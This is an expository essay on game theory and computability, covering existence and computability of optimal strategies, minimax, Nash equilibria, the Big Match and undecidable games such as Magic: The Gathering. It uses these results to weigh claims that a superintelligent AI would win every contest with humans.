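# Optimal strategies in competitive games and markets: whether they exist, whether they can be computed, and what this means for superintelligent AI

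## Games, strategies and three meanings of "optimal"

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what one participant gets depends on what the others do. It covers chess and poker, as well as auctions, price wars and military standoffs. Much of it deals with how a player should choose and how good a result the player can count on. These questions also come up in the debate over artificial intelligence, where some people argue that a sufficiently capable system would win any contest with human beings. *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that in an open conflict, superintelligences would crush humanity "as easily as modern algorithms crush the world's best humans at chess".

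The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest" (as reported by Wikipedia). A program that only plays chess doesn't meet this definition, however well it plays. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses a stricter definition, under which a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

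Whether chess is a good guide to other contests depends on the contest, so it makes sense to judge the claim one domain at a time. The checks have a natural order:

1. Does an optimal strategy exist?
2. Could any program find it, given unlimited time and memory?
3. Could a program find it in a realistic amount of time?
4. If not, how close can an approximation come?
5. How much does extra skill win? A player who wins 52% of games and a player who wins all of them are both "better".
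6. Is the contest a market, and if so, does that change the answers?

The claim can still be true if the answer to an early question in the list is "no". For example, programs beat every human at chess, although nobody has worked out perfect play.

### What a game consists of

*Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines a game as a formal model of an interactive situation. The model lists the players, the moves available to each, what each player knows when moving, and each player's payoff for every possible outcome. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player likes that outcome. When chance plays a part, players weight each payoff by its probability and compare the averages.

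A strategy is a complete rule for what a player does in every situation the game can reach. In chess, it would give a reply to every position the opponent could bring about, so a general plan such as "attack on the king's side" is not a strategy in this sense. A player using a mixed strategy chooses among moves at random with fixed probabilities.

Later sections rely on two distinctions between games. The first is whether a game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as in chess or two-player poker. Trade is not zero-sum, and neither are most wars, because a war can leave both sides worse off. The second distinction concerns what the players know. In a game of perfect information, players move one at a time and know every earlier move, as in chess. Poker has hidden information because each player holds cards that the others cannot see. Rock-paper-scissors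 also lacks perfect information, because both players move at once.

A mathematical analysis of a game starts from a list of the players and their possible moves. The rules of chess provide that list, but an analyst has to write it for a conflict between states, or between people and machines, because no rulebook exists. If a player finds a move that the analyst left out, the analysis describes a different game from the one being played.

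### Best against whom?

Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, choosing independently each round. A win scores 1 point, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0. Always playing paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, so it averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, meaning the strategy with the highest average score against a particular opponent strategy. This is one common meaning of "optimal", and it assumes that the player knows how the opponent behaves.

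Without that knowledge, always playing paper seems risky, because an opponent who notices the habit can switch to scissors and win 1 every round. A cautious player may prefer the guaranteed strategy (maximin), which has the best worst case. Here that means choosing each move at random with probability one third. Whatever the opponent does, this mix is equally likely to win, tie or lose, so it averages exactly 0.

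That 0 is the value of the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, the value is the average result that each side can guarantee, or come as close as it likes to guaranteeing, whatever the other does. For the standard case, *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) stresses that the guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the strategy in advance, meaning its probabilities but not the outcome of the next draw. A strategy's exploitability is how far its average result falls below the value against the opponent best suited to beat it. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1 a round, and the equal mix has 0.

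The remaining meaning of "optimal" is membership in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1951 that every finite game has at least one, provided that players may mix. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players mixing the three moves equally. This is also the guaranteed strategy, because in two-player zero-sum games with a value that both sides can secure, a strategy is part of an equilibrium exactly when it is a guaranteed strategy. People who work mostly on such games tend to use the terms interchangeably.

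Neither of them makes the most of the rock-heavy opponent. The equal mix earns 0 a round against that player and gives up the 0.25 that paper would bring. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) covers a middle course between the equal mix and always playing paper, called the restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent follows the predicted pattern with some probability *p* and otherwise does whatever hurts the player most, then looks for the best strategy under that assumption. Against the rock-heavy opponent, the equal mix is still best as long as *p* is below two thirds. Between two thirds and eight ninths, the best choice is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. Above eight ninths, it is best to play paper every time.

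| Strategy | Average per round against the rock-heavy player | Worst case per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two thirds, rock one third | about +0.17 | about −0.33 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |

So a player should be quite sure of the prediction before relying on it completely, and real opponents give some reason for doubt. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014) found that people played each move close to a third of the time overall, with a slight excess of rock, perhaps because it was the leftmost choice on the screen. Overall frequencies can also mislead. Somebody who plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation, an example in *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023), plays each move exactly a third of the time but loses every round to anyone who spots the pattern.

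### What the difference is worth

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, using 43 simple programs, most of them from competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Some of the programs were deliberately weak. Every match lasted 1,000 rounds, and each program's score was its average result against opponents drawn from the pool.

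Playing at random, which is the equilibrium strategy, averaged 0. Always playing paper lost about 613 points a match on average, and 999 of a possible 1,000 against its worst opponent. The top program, Greenberg, gained an average of 288. It keeps many competing predictions of what the opponent will do and acts on those that have done best so far. It lost no more than about 4 points a match to any other program in the pool, so its high average came with very little apparent risk.

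The word "apparent" is needed because the measured risk depends on the opponent. On average, the 43 programs lost 316 points a match against their toughest opponent in the pool. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning programs specifically to beat each of them, the average loss rose to 420. Low exploitability against a given set of rivals is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than a proof.

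Results in poker are similar. One method in *Nonparametric Strategy Test* plays an approximate equilibrium for a while, collects observations and then switches to a best response. Against weak programs in two-player limit Texas hold'em, it earned significantly more than playing the approximate equilibrium throughout. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a newer system trained to exploit poor play. In Leduc hold'em, a much reduced form of poker, it won most against reckless opponents and little against cautious ones. It roughly broke even against the equilibrium strategy, since even a skilled exploiter can win only as much as the opponent's mistakes allow.

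### When the interests are not opposed

The meanings of "optimal" differ more outside zero-sum games. Turocy and von Stengel give the example of an internet provider that chooses between high-quality and low-quality service, and a customer who decides whether to buy. The contract lets the customer leave if the service is bad. Buying is worth 2 to her if the service is good and 0 if it is bad, while not buying is worth 1 either way.

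This game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises. In one, the provider offers high quality and she buys; in the other, the provider offers low quality and she stays away. Buying is her best response to high quality and is part of an equilibrium that both sides prefer, but her guaranteed strategy is to stay away and take the certain 1. However intelligent she is, no choice is optimal for her until we specify what she may assume about the provider.

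Economists face the same difficulty when the uncertainty is about the world rather than an opponent. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that researchers broadly agree on discarding an option if another does at least as well in every possible case and better in some, but disagree on how to choose among the options that remain. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that situations with a best decision rule "are rare and uninteresting".

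One solution is to average over environments. AIXI, an idealised agent that Genewein and colleagues treat as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, earns the highest expected reward over all environments that a program could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. In game theory terms, it is a best response to a weighted mixture of environments. It does not do best in every individual environment, and a different weighting would give a different "optimal" agent. AIXI is also not computable, so no one could run it.

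### What a program can work out

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite list of instructions. It can be thought of as a computer program with no limit on time or memory. Something is computable if a program that always finishes can produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that if a Turing machine cannot compute a function, no computer that anyone could build will compute it, however fast, on the usual assumption that the model captures what computers do.

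A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single program answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Turing proved that no program can do this for all programs and inputs.

Suppose such a program, D, existed. Programs are text, and text can be encoded as a number, so one program can be the input to another. We could therefore write a program, H, that takes any program as input and uses D to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If D's output is "stops", H loops forever. If D's output is "runs forever", H stops. When H is given its own text, it does the opposite of what D's output says it will do, so D is wrong about H and cannot exist.

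Undecidability applies to families of questions. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable Problems*, points out that a single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. Whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess is a single question of this kind, so perfect chess is not hard to find because of undecidability.

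What makes it hard is the amount of work. Computer scientists sort decidable problems by how the work grows as the problem gets bigger, and four classes come up repeatedly:

- P: problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. This is the usual standard for "feasible".
- NP: problems where a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer that quickly, whether or not it can find one.
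- PSPACE: problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory that grows as a fixed power of the size, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME: problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows exponentially, for instance doubling (or worse) with each unit of size.

Exponential growth soon becomes hopeless. A task that takes one step per second and doubles with each added unit would, at size 60, outlast the present age of the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* uses chess as its example of an EXPTIME problem, with the board enlarged to *n* by *n* squares so that there is something to grow. Each class in the list contains the one before it. Mathematicians have proved that P and EXPTIME differ, so some problems in EXPTIME have no feasible method. Whether P and NP differ is still open, although most experts believe that they do.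 (Finding a Nash equilibrium falls into a class of its own, PPAD.)

### Perfect, unbeaten, or always winning

People who argue about superintelligence often confuse three claims: that a superintelligent AI would play perfectly, that no human would beat it, and that it would win in every domain.

Perfect play means matching the best possible strategy, however well humans play. In a two-player zero-sum game, this means having an exploitability of zero. Being unbeatable by humans is often much easier. Chess programs manage it, but nobody has shown that they play perfectly. Dominitz and Manski make a related distinction in statistics with missing data. They call a machine superhuman if it handles such problems better than people do, and reserve "superintelligent" for one that would somehow solve them.

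Neither implies winning everywhere. A perfect tic-tac-toe player only draws against a competent child. In rock-paper-scissors, a person facing the perfect strategy still wins a third of the rounds on average and comes out about even over a long match. These games are small and were chosen to make the point. Many wars and economies probably leave far more room for skill, but finding out how much requires studying the particular domain.

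The distinction also helps show which objections are relevant. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligent AI to chess programs that people cannot beat, and this comparison does not require perfect play. The objection that perfect strategies are often impossible to compute therefore counts against their argument only if the critic can also show that humans could exploit the imperfections. Genewein and colleagues accept that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list the halting problem and the complexity classes among its limits. They add that it is hard to predict particular capabilities from such limits, and that approximate solutions often do well in practice with far less computation than the worst case would need.

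Bostrom's definition of superintelligence concerns cognitive performance, so it does not settle the matter either. A system could outperform every human cognitively and still face contests in which better thinking changes the result very little.

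## Checking that an optimal strategy exists

An analyst seldom has to prove from scratch that a game has an optimal strategy. Mathematicians have proved existence for several broad classes of games, so the job is mostly to find a class that the game belongs to. Four questions usually settle it:

1. Is the game finite? This means a finite number of players, each with a finite number of strategies. Any game with a maximum length and a limited choice of moves at each turn qualifies.
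2. Does it have perfect information?
3. Does it have exactly two players, with directly opposed interests?
4. If it is infinite, is that because players choose from a continuous range, or because play never ends?

| Kind of game | Theorem | What exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finite, perfect information | Zermelo, Kuhn | An equilibrium in which nobody randomises |
| Finite, two players, zero-sum | Von Neumann (minimax) | A value, and a guaranteed strategy for each side |
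| Any other finite game | Nash | At least one equilibrium, perhaps a mixed one |
| Continuous choices and payoffs, within closed limits | Glicksberg | At least one equilibrium, perhaps a mixed one |
| Endless play, perfect information, one side wins | Martin | A winning strategy for one side, if the winning condition is a "Borel" one |
| Endless rounds, two players, zero-sum, finitely many states and moves | Mertens and Neyman | A value that each side can at least approach |

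A game that fits no row may still have an optimal strategy, but somebody has to prove it for that particular game.

### Working backwards from the end

In one game, two players alternately remove one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The game is easiest to analyse from the end. A player who faces an empty pile has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. A player who faces 1, 2 or 3 counters wins by taking them all. With 4 counters, every move leaves 3, 2 or 1, and the opponent wins. With 5, 6 or 7, the player can leave 4 and win. With 8, every move leaves 7, 6 or 5, so the player loses. The pattern continues, so the player to move loses from any multiple of 4 and wins from any other number by leaving a multiple of 4.

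This method is called backward induction. In a two-player game that can end in a win, a loss or a draw, the analyst labels the final positions first, then any position whose possible successors all have labels. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position. If there is no such move but some move leads to a draw, the position is a draw. Otherwise it is a loss. Since the game has a maximum length, the analyst eventually labels the opening position.

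*On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2017) states that in every two-player game of complete information with alternating moves and a finite number of stages, either the first player can force a win, the second player can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. This includes chess, which is finite because its current rules end the game as a draw after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. In 1953 the mathematician Harold Kuhn extended the result to any number of players and any payoffs. At each position, the player to move picks the option with the highest payoff for them, given how play will continue from there. The resulting strategies form a Nash equilibrium in which no player needs to randomise.

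The first proof by backward induction seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book of 1944, according to Schwalbe and Walker (1997) in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*. Textbooks often credit the method to Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913, but Schwalbe and Walker translated that paper and found no backward induction in it. Zermelo mainly wanted to know how many moves a player in a winning position needs to force the win. He answered that it never takes more moves than the game has positions, because a player who wins after a position has repeated could have played the winning continuation the first time. Dénes König pointed out that this assumes the opponent would also play the same way both times. László Kalmár closed this gap in a paper of 1928–29, which also contains a clear statement of the win, loss or draw result.

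### When both sides choose at once

Backward induction doesn't work for a penalty kick in football, because the kicker and the goalkeeper choose at the same moment. Suppose the kicker's chances of scoring are as follows, with left and right as the kicker sees them:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kick left | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Kick right | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A kicker who always shoots right scores at least 60% of the time, and no other fixed choice guarantees as much. A keeper who always dives left concedes at most 80% of the time. Neither player can guarantee a better result without randomising.

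Suppose the kicker shoots left with probability *p*. If the keeper dives left, the chance of a goal is 0.5*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), and if the keeper dives right, it is 0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one third, and the kicker then scores 70% of the time whichever way the keeper dives. If the keeper dives each way half the time, the chance of a goal is also 70% whichever way the kicker shoots. Each side can guarantee 0.7, so that is the value of the game. The kicker's optimal strategy is to shoot right twice as often as left, even though the highest chance of scoring in the table, 0.9, comes from shooting left.

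Von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928, which states that mixing closes the gap this way in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Holzman (2023) explains in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* that mixing removes the advantage of knowing the opponent's strategy before choosing one's own.

In one proof, the players meet repeatedly, each using a learning rule that in the long run does almost as well as the best single move would have done against the opponent's actual choices. Such rules exist for every finite game. Suppose the highest scoring rate the kicker could guarantee were 65%, and the lowest the keeper could hold him to were 75%. Against any mix of dives, some kick would then score at least 75% of the time, so the kicker's rule would average nearly 75% or more. Against any mix of kicks, some dive would concede at most 65%, so the keeper's rule would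 hold the average to about 65% or less. The same series of kicks cannot have both averages, so there is no gap between the two rates.

### Nash's theorem and continuous choices

The proof of Nash's theorem, that every finite game has an equilibrium, starts from any set of mixed strategies, one per player. For each player and each unmixed strategy, we calculate how much the player would gain by switching to it, counting a loss as zero. We then add each gain to that strategy's probability and rescale each player's probabilities to sum to 1.

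For example, suppose the kicker and the keeper both choose each side half the time. The kicker cannot gain by switching. The keeper can cut the scoring chance from 0.70 to 0.65 by always diving left, a gain of 0.05. The rule therefore raises the keeper's probability of diving left from 0.5 to 0.55/1.05, or about 0.52.

Small changes in the starting strategies produce only small changes in the result, so the rule is continuous. The possible combinations of mixed strategies form a solid region that has no holes and includes its boundary. By a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer, any continuous rule that maps such a region into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The adjustment therefore leaves at least one combination of strategies unchanged.

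That combination must be an equilibrium. Among the strategies that a player uses, at least one does no better than the player's current average, so its gain is zero. If any other strategy had a positive gain, the rescaling would reduce the probability of the one with zero gain. But the rescaling changes nothing at this point, so every gain is zero and no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The proof doesn't give a practical way to find the point, and for large games finding it may take too much computation to be practical.

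In 1952 Irving Glicksberg extended the result to games where players choose from a continuous range, such as a price or a location. His theorem requires each player's set of choices to be compact, which for a range of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints. It also requires payoffs to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in anyone's choice changes the payoffs only slightly.

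Suppose a thief and a guard each choose a point on a road one kilometre long, and the thief's payoff is the square of the distance between them. The guard's best choice is the middle, which holds the thief to at most 1/4. The thief can secure 1/4 on average by tossing a coin to choose between the two ends. In two-player zero-sum games, even payoffs that jump are acceptable, as long as the payoff at every jump is no lower than the payoffs just beside it, or at every jump is no higher.

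### Games without an optimal strategy

If two players each write down a positive integer and the larger number wins, no number is best, because the next one beats it. Choosing at random doesn't help. Holzman uses a version in which Player 1 wins ties. Player 1's probabilities must add up to 1, so there is always some number that Player 1 will match or exceed less than once in a million games, and Player 2 can choose it. The best winning chance that Player 1 can guarantee is therefore 0. By the same reasoning, Player 2 cannot guarantee to hold Player 1's chance below 1, so the gap between what the two players can guarantee is as wide as it could be.

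Holzman proves that every two-player game where someone always wins, but which has no value, contains the larger-number game. This means one can restrict each player to some of their strategies so that the remaining game has the same structure. If the numbers have an upper limit, an optimal strategy does exist, which is to name the limit. Real contests of escalation presumably all have such limits, set by money, weapons or time. If one side has a higher limit, that may matter more than which side reasons better.

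Limiting the players' choices does not always ensure that an optimal strategy exists. In a game that Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957, one player picks a number *x* and the other a number *y*, both from 0 to 1. The first player wins 1 if *y* is below *x* or more than ½ above it, and loses 1 if *y* is above *x* by less than ½. If *y* equals *x* or *x* + ½, neither player wins.

The first player can guarantee an average of 1/3 by choosing 0 a third of the time and 1 the rest of the time. Any *y* strictly between 0 and ½ then beats the 0 and loses to the 1, which gives the first player −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3. Choosing *y* = 1 loses to the 0 and ties with the 1, which also gives 1/3, and every other *y* is worse for the second player. The second player's best strategy is to choose ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, which holds the first player to an average of at most 3/7.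 Because 1/3 is less than 3/7, the game has no value.

Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, trace the problem to a race to get as close as possible to ½ while staying below it. No number below ½ is closest to it, and the payoffs jump at the boundary in a way that violates Glicksberg's conditions. The game can also be read as a contest between two commanders who divide their forces between two battlefields, where one commander has a head start. The failure depends on the threshold being exactly ½. The game has a value of 1/3 if the threshold is slightly higher and ½ if it is slightly lower.

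Their results for simplified versions of the game may matter more in practice. An analyst with a computer would normally replace the continuous range with a grid of evenly spaced numbers, which makes the game finite and guarantees that it has a value. On a grid with an even number of steps, that value is 2/5. With an odd number it is 3/7, but adjusting the payoffs near the boundary to resemble the original more closely can change it to 1/3, 2/5 or ½. Making the grid finer doesn't remove these differences. The value ½ is outside the range from 1/3 to 3/7, so the solution to a simplified game can differ from the original by more than one would expect.

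### A value that one side can only approach

The Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957, has a value, but one player can only come close to securing it. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman describe the game with pebbles in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*. In each round, one player hides one or two pebbles, and the other guesses how many. The hider gains a point if the guess is wrong and loses a point if it is right. The first time the hider hides a single pebble, the result of that round repeats in every later round.

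The guesser can hold the hider to an average of 0 by guessing at random. If the hider knows how many rounds there will be, he can also guarantee an average of 0 by hiding a single pebble with probability 1/(*k* + 1) when *k* rounds remain, including the current one. With two rounds left, that probability is one third. If the guess is "one", the hider loses both rounds a third of the time. Otherwise he gains a point and plays a last round that averages 0, so his overall average is −2/3 + 2/3 = 0. A guess of "two" gives the same average.

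If the hider doesn't know the length, no strategy guarantees him 0. Suppose he decides in advance how likely he is to stop at each round. The guesser can say "one" until nearly all of the hider's chance of stopping has passed, and "two" after that. If the hider stops before the guesser switches, he locks in a loss, and if he doesn't, he loses nearly every round after the switch. In a long game, the average he can guarantee is barely above −1, the worst possible.

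In 1968 David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed that the hider can do much better by reacting to the guesses. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) presents their strategy. The hider keeps track of *m*, the number of times the guesser has said "one" minus the number of times the guesser has said "two". He hides a single pebble with probability 1/(*m* + *M* + 1)², where *M* is a whole number that he fixes at the start. If the guesser has mostly said "one", the hider has been winning and has little reason to risk stopping. If the guesser has mostly said "two", the hider has been losing, but another "two" at the moment he stops would make him win forever. A larger *M* brings the hider's guarantee closer to 0 in sufficiently long games, but never all the way to 0.

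The strategy requires a running count that can grow without limit, but Hansen and colleagues proved that the hider can get as close to 0 as he likes using only the round number and one bit of memory, updated partly at random. This works only if the memory is secret. If it is public, no fixed amount lets the hider guarantee noticeably more than the worst possible result, according to *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025).

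Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every two-player, zero-sum game of this type with finitely many states and moves has a value. This result depends on how one averages the endless series of payoffs. In *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, Neyman (2026) constructs an averaging rule that gives the same result when the whole series shifts by one round, but under which the Big Match has no value. With this rule, the hider can guarantee himself only the worst result, but the guesser cannot hold him below an even score. Such rules can put all their weight on a vanishing share of the rounds, so a real contest is unlikely to use one.

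### Endless games that neither side can win by force

When a game never ends, perfect information does not guarantee that either player has a winning strategy. Suppose two players take turns naming digits forever. The first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a set fixed in advance, and the second player wins otherwise. In 1953 David Gale and F. M. Stewart proved that for some sets neither player has a winning strategy. Their proof uses the axiom of choice, an assumption that allows infinitely many selections without a rule for making them.

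We go through a list of all the strategies either player could use. For each one, we pick a sequence of moves that could occur when a player uses it and that we haven't already picked, and count that sequence as a win for the opponent. Every strategy allows so many sequences that an unused one is always available. Each strategy therefore loses in at least one sequence, so neither player has a winning strategy.

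The selections are arbitrary, so nobody can write down a rule for the resulting set. In 1975 Donald Martin proved that one player always has a winning strategy if the set is Borel. Roughly, a set is Borel if it can be built from conditions on finitely many moves using "not" and finite or countably infinite lists joined by "and" or "or". For example, "the digit 7 appears infinitely often" is a Borel condition. It is hard to think of a contest people would actually hold whose winning condition isn't Borel, so games in which neither player has a winning strategy have little bearing on claims about real opponents.

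### What existence does not give

Real players have limited time and a limited number of distinguishable options, so it is usually reasonable to model a real contest as a finite game, which always has an equilibrium. The argument that no player could dominate war or business because they have no optimal strategy is therefore weak. But the existence of an optimal strategy does not guarantee that a player who uses it will win.

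An optimal strategy doesn't guarantee a win. In the counters game with 20 counters, the player to move, however intelligent, loses to anyone who knows to leave multiples of 4. A perfect goalkeeper in the penalty example still concedes 70% of the time. Perfect play in chess may lead only to a draw. Zermelo left that question open and remarked that chess would lose its character as a game if it were answered exactly.

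The guarantee is weaker still with three or more players. Suppose three people each show heads or tails. Anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1, and nobody pays if all three match. Everyone tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium. Each player is the odd one out a quarter of the time and loses 2, and somebody else is the odd one out half the time, when the player gains 1, so each player's average payoff is 0.

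If two of the players secretly agree to show the same side every round, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 a round on average, even while following an equilibrium strategy. If the pair also choose their common side by a secret coin toss, no other strategy does better against them. A very capable player can therefore lose steadily to two less capable players who cooperate, at least in a game with payoffs like these.

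The coin game also has more than one equilibrium. If everyone always shows heads, or everyone always shows tails, anyone who switches alone loses 2. A player who follows the heads equilibrium while the other two follow the tails equilibrium loses 2 every round, although all three are playing equilibrium strategies. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where every equilibrium strategy is also a guaranteed strategy. In other games, a player also has to predict which equilibrium the others will follow.

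Finally, one can prove that a winning strategy exists without finding it. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides with a chain of their stones. A full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so draws are impossible. Since Hex is also finite and has perfect information, one of the players must have a winning strategy.

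Nash showed that the first player has the winning strategy. Suppose the second player had one. The first player could put a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as though moving second. If the strategy required a stone on the cell that already held the extra one, the first player could put a new stone on any empty cell and treat that as the extra stone. An extra stone never hurts its owner in Hex, so the first player would win too. The two players cannot both win the same game, so the second player has no winning strategy and the first player must have one.

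This argument is called strategy stealing. It applies to a Hex board of any size, but it doesn't show where the first player should put even the first stone. It also doesn't apply to chess, where having to move can turn a safe position into a lost one.

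## Checking whether any program could find an optimal strategy

Nash's argument doesn't give the winning moves in Hex, but a program could find them, because a board of a given size allows only finitely many games. The same is true of most games that people play, so the first thing to check is whether the game is finite.

### The test for finite games

Suppose a game has perfect information and somebody can write down a finite list of its positions and the legal moves from each. A program can then label the positions backwards from the end, as in the counters game, even if the rules allow play to continue forever. The program repeats the labelling until a full pass through the list adds no new labels. Neither player can force a win from a position that is still unlabelled, so that position is a draw if endless play counts as a draw. In a won position, the player should choose the move that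 leads to the quickest forced win, because otherwise they could keep moving between won positions forever without winning.

Games with hidden information or simultaneous moves also need a limit on the length of play, so that each player has finitely many unmixed strategies. If the game is zero-sum with two players, a program can then calculate a guaranteed strategy exactly. With more players, it can calculate a Nash equilibrium to any desired accuracy.

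Chess and a hand of poker both pass this test, which ignores how long the calculation takes. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019), in *Magic*, cite an observation by Erik Demaine and Robert Hearn that almost every real-world game passes trivially. A game can fail only if something in it has no limit, such as the numbers that players may name, the size of the board or the length of play. (Best responses to an opponent that is itself a program, and prices in some idealised markets, can also be non-computable.)

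### Games about naming numbers

The simplest example in Poonen's survey is a game based on a fixed computer program. Player A names a positive integer and wins if the program stops within that many steps. Otherwise player B wins. A can win by naming a large enough number if the program eventually stops, and B always wins if it runs forever. Working out from the rules which player can win therefore means solving the halting problem, which no program can do for every game of this type.

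In 1957 Michael Rabin described a single game in which we know who can win, but no program can play the winning strategy. Poonen gives a version with three moves:

1. A names a whole number, *x*.
2. B names a whole number, *y*.
3. A names a whole number, *z*.

A wins if *x* + *y* is the number in place *z* on a certain endless list, and B wins otherwise. A program prints the list, so a referee can check who won by running the program until it reaches place *z*.

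The list must leave out infinitely many numbers, but no program may be able to print an infinite set made up only of missing numbers. Emil Post proved in 1944 that such lists exist. To build one, we can number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and run them side by side, a few steps at a time. The first time program *e* prints a number above 2 to the power *e*, we add that number to the list.

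Very few numbers are on this list. It includes at most 19 of the numbers up to a million, because program 20 and all later programs can only add numbers above a million. So infinitely many numbers are missing from it. But a program that prints infinitely many different numbers must eventually print one large enough to go on the list, so it cannot print only missing numbers.

B can always win because some number larger than *x* is missing from the list, and B can name the difference between that number and *x*. For example, if A says 10 and 14 is missing, B says 4, and A can't win with any *z*.

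Now suppose a program chooses B's replies. We could run it on *x* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and print *x* + *y* each time. Each sum is at least as large as *x*, so this would print infinitely many different numbers. If the program always won, none of these numbers would be on the list, which is impossible. So every program for B loses to at least one *x*, and an opponent with a copy of the program can find such an *x* by searching.

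No program plays this game perfectly, but with the list above, a very short program that chooses at random can make B's chance of losing as small as we like. Suppose A says 1,000. B can pick a target at random between 1,001 and 1,001,000 and name the difference. At most 19 of those million targets are on the list, so B's chance of losing is less than 1 in 50,000. A wider range reduces it further.

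In 1982 J. P. Jones found versions in which the referee only has to do arithmetic. The players name whole numbers, and the value of a fixed polynomial (a formula that only adds, subtracts and multiplies) at those numbers decides who wins. Jones relied on a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970. By that theorem, no program can tell, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in integers. The proof converts a program into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops, so an equation can replace Rabin's list.

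Even a small game of this kind can be hard to judge. In one example, A names *a*, B names *b*, and A then names *c* and *d*. A wins if (*a* + *b*)² + 1 = (*c* + 2)(*d* + 2). If the left side is prime, A cannot write it as a product of two numbers that are both at least 2, so B wins. B therefore has a winning strategy exactly if infinitely many primes are one more than a square, which is one of the problems the mathematician Edmund Landau listed in 1912. This game doesn't have Rabin's property, though, because if B has a winning strategy, a program can play it by searching for the next suitable prime.

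### Magic: The Gathering

*Magic: The Gathering* is a commercial card game with over 20,000 different cards. Two players cast spells and summon creatures. Churchill and colleagues showed how to arrange a position in the game that works as a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

Each creature in a certain group stands for one square of the machine's tape. The creature's type, such as Elf or Demon, represents the symbol on that square. Its toughness, which is the amount of damage that kills it, shows how far the square is from the one that the machine is reading. The creature on the current square has a toughness of 2, its neighbours have 3, and so on. Green creatures are to the left and white ones to the right. One step of the computation goes as follows:

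1. A player called Alice casts a spell that lowers every creature's toughness by 2 for the turn. Only the creature on the current square dies.
2. Another card reacts to the dead creature's type by creating a new creature. For example, a card that replaces a dead Aetherborn with a white Sliver carries out the instruction "on reading symbol 1, write symbol 18 and move left".
3. Further spells raise the toughness of the creatures on one side by 1 and lower it by 1 on the other, which moves the machine along the tape.

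Neither player has any choices. One card forces Alice to cast the only card in her hand, and her opponent, Bob, has no cards to play. If the machine stops, Alice gets a blue creature, which completes a set of colours and wins her the game. If it never stops, the game is a draw under the rules. A program that could predict the result of every such position could therefore solve the halting problem.

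A more intelligent player would do no better or worse in these positions, because no decisions remain. The difficulty affects a player who must decide earlier whether to enter such a position.

Each position still has an answer, but proving it may be impossible. Poonen explains that if a family of questions is undecidable, any suitable system of axioms leaves infinitely many of them unsettled. Here, the unsettled positions must be draws, because if Alice wins, playing the game out proves it. So if the standard axioms of mathematics prove only true statements about whole numbers, there are drawn positions that those axioms cannot prove are draws.

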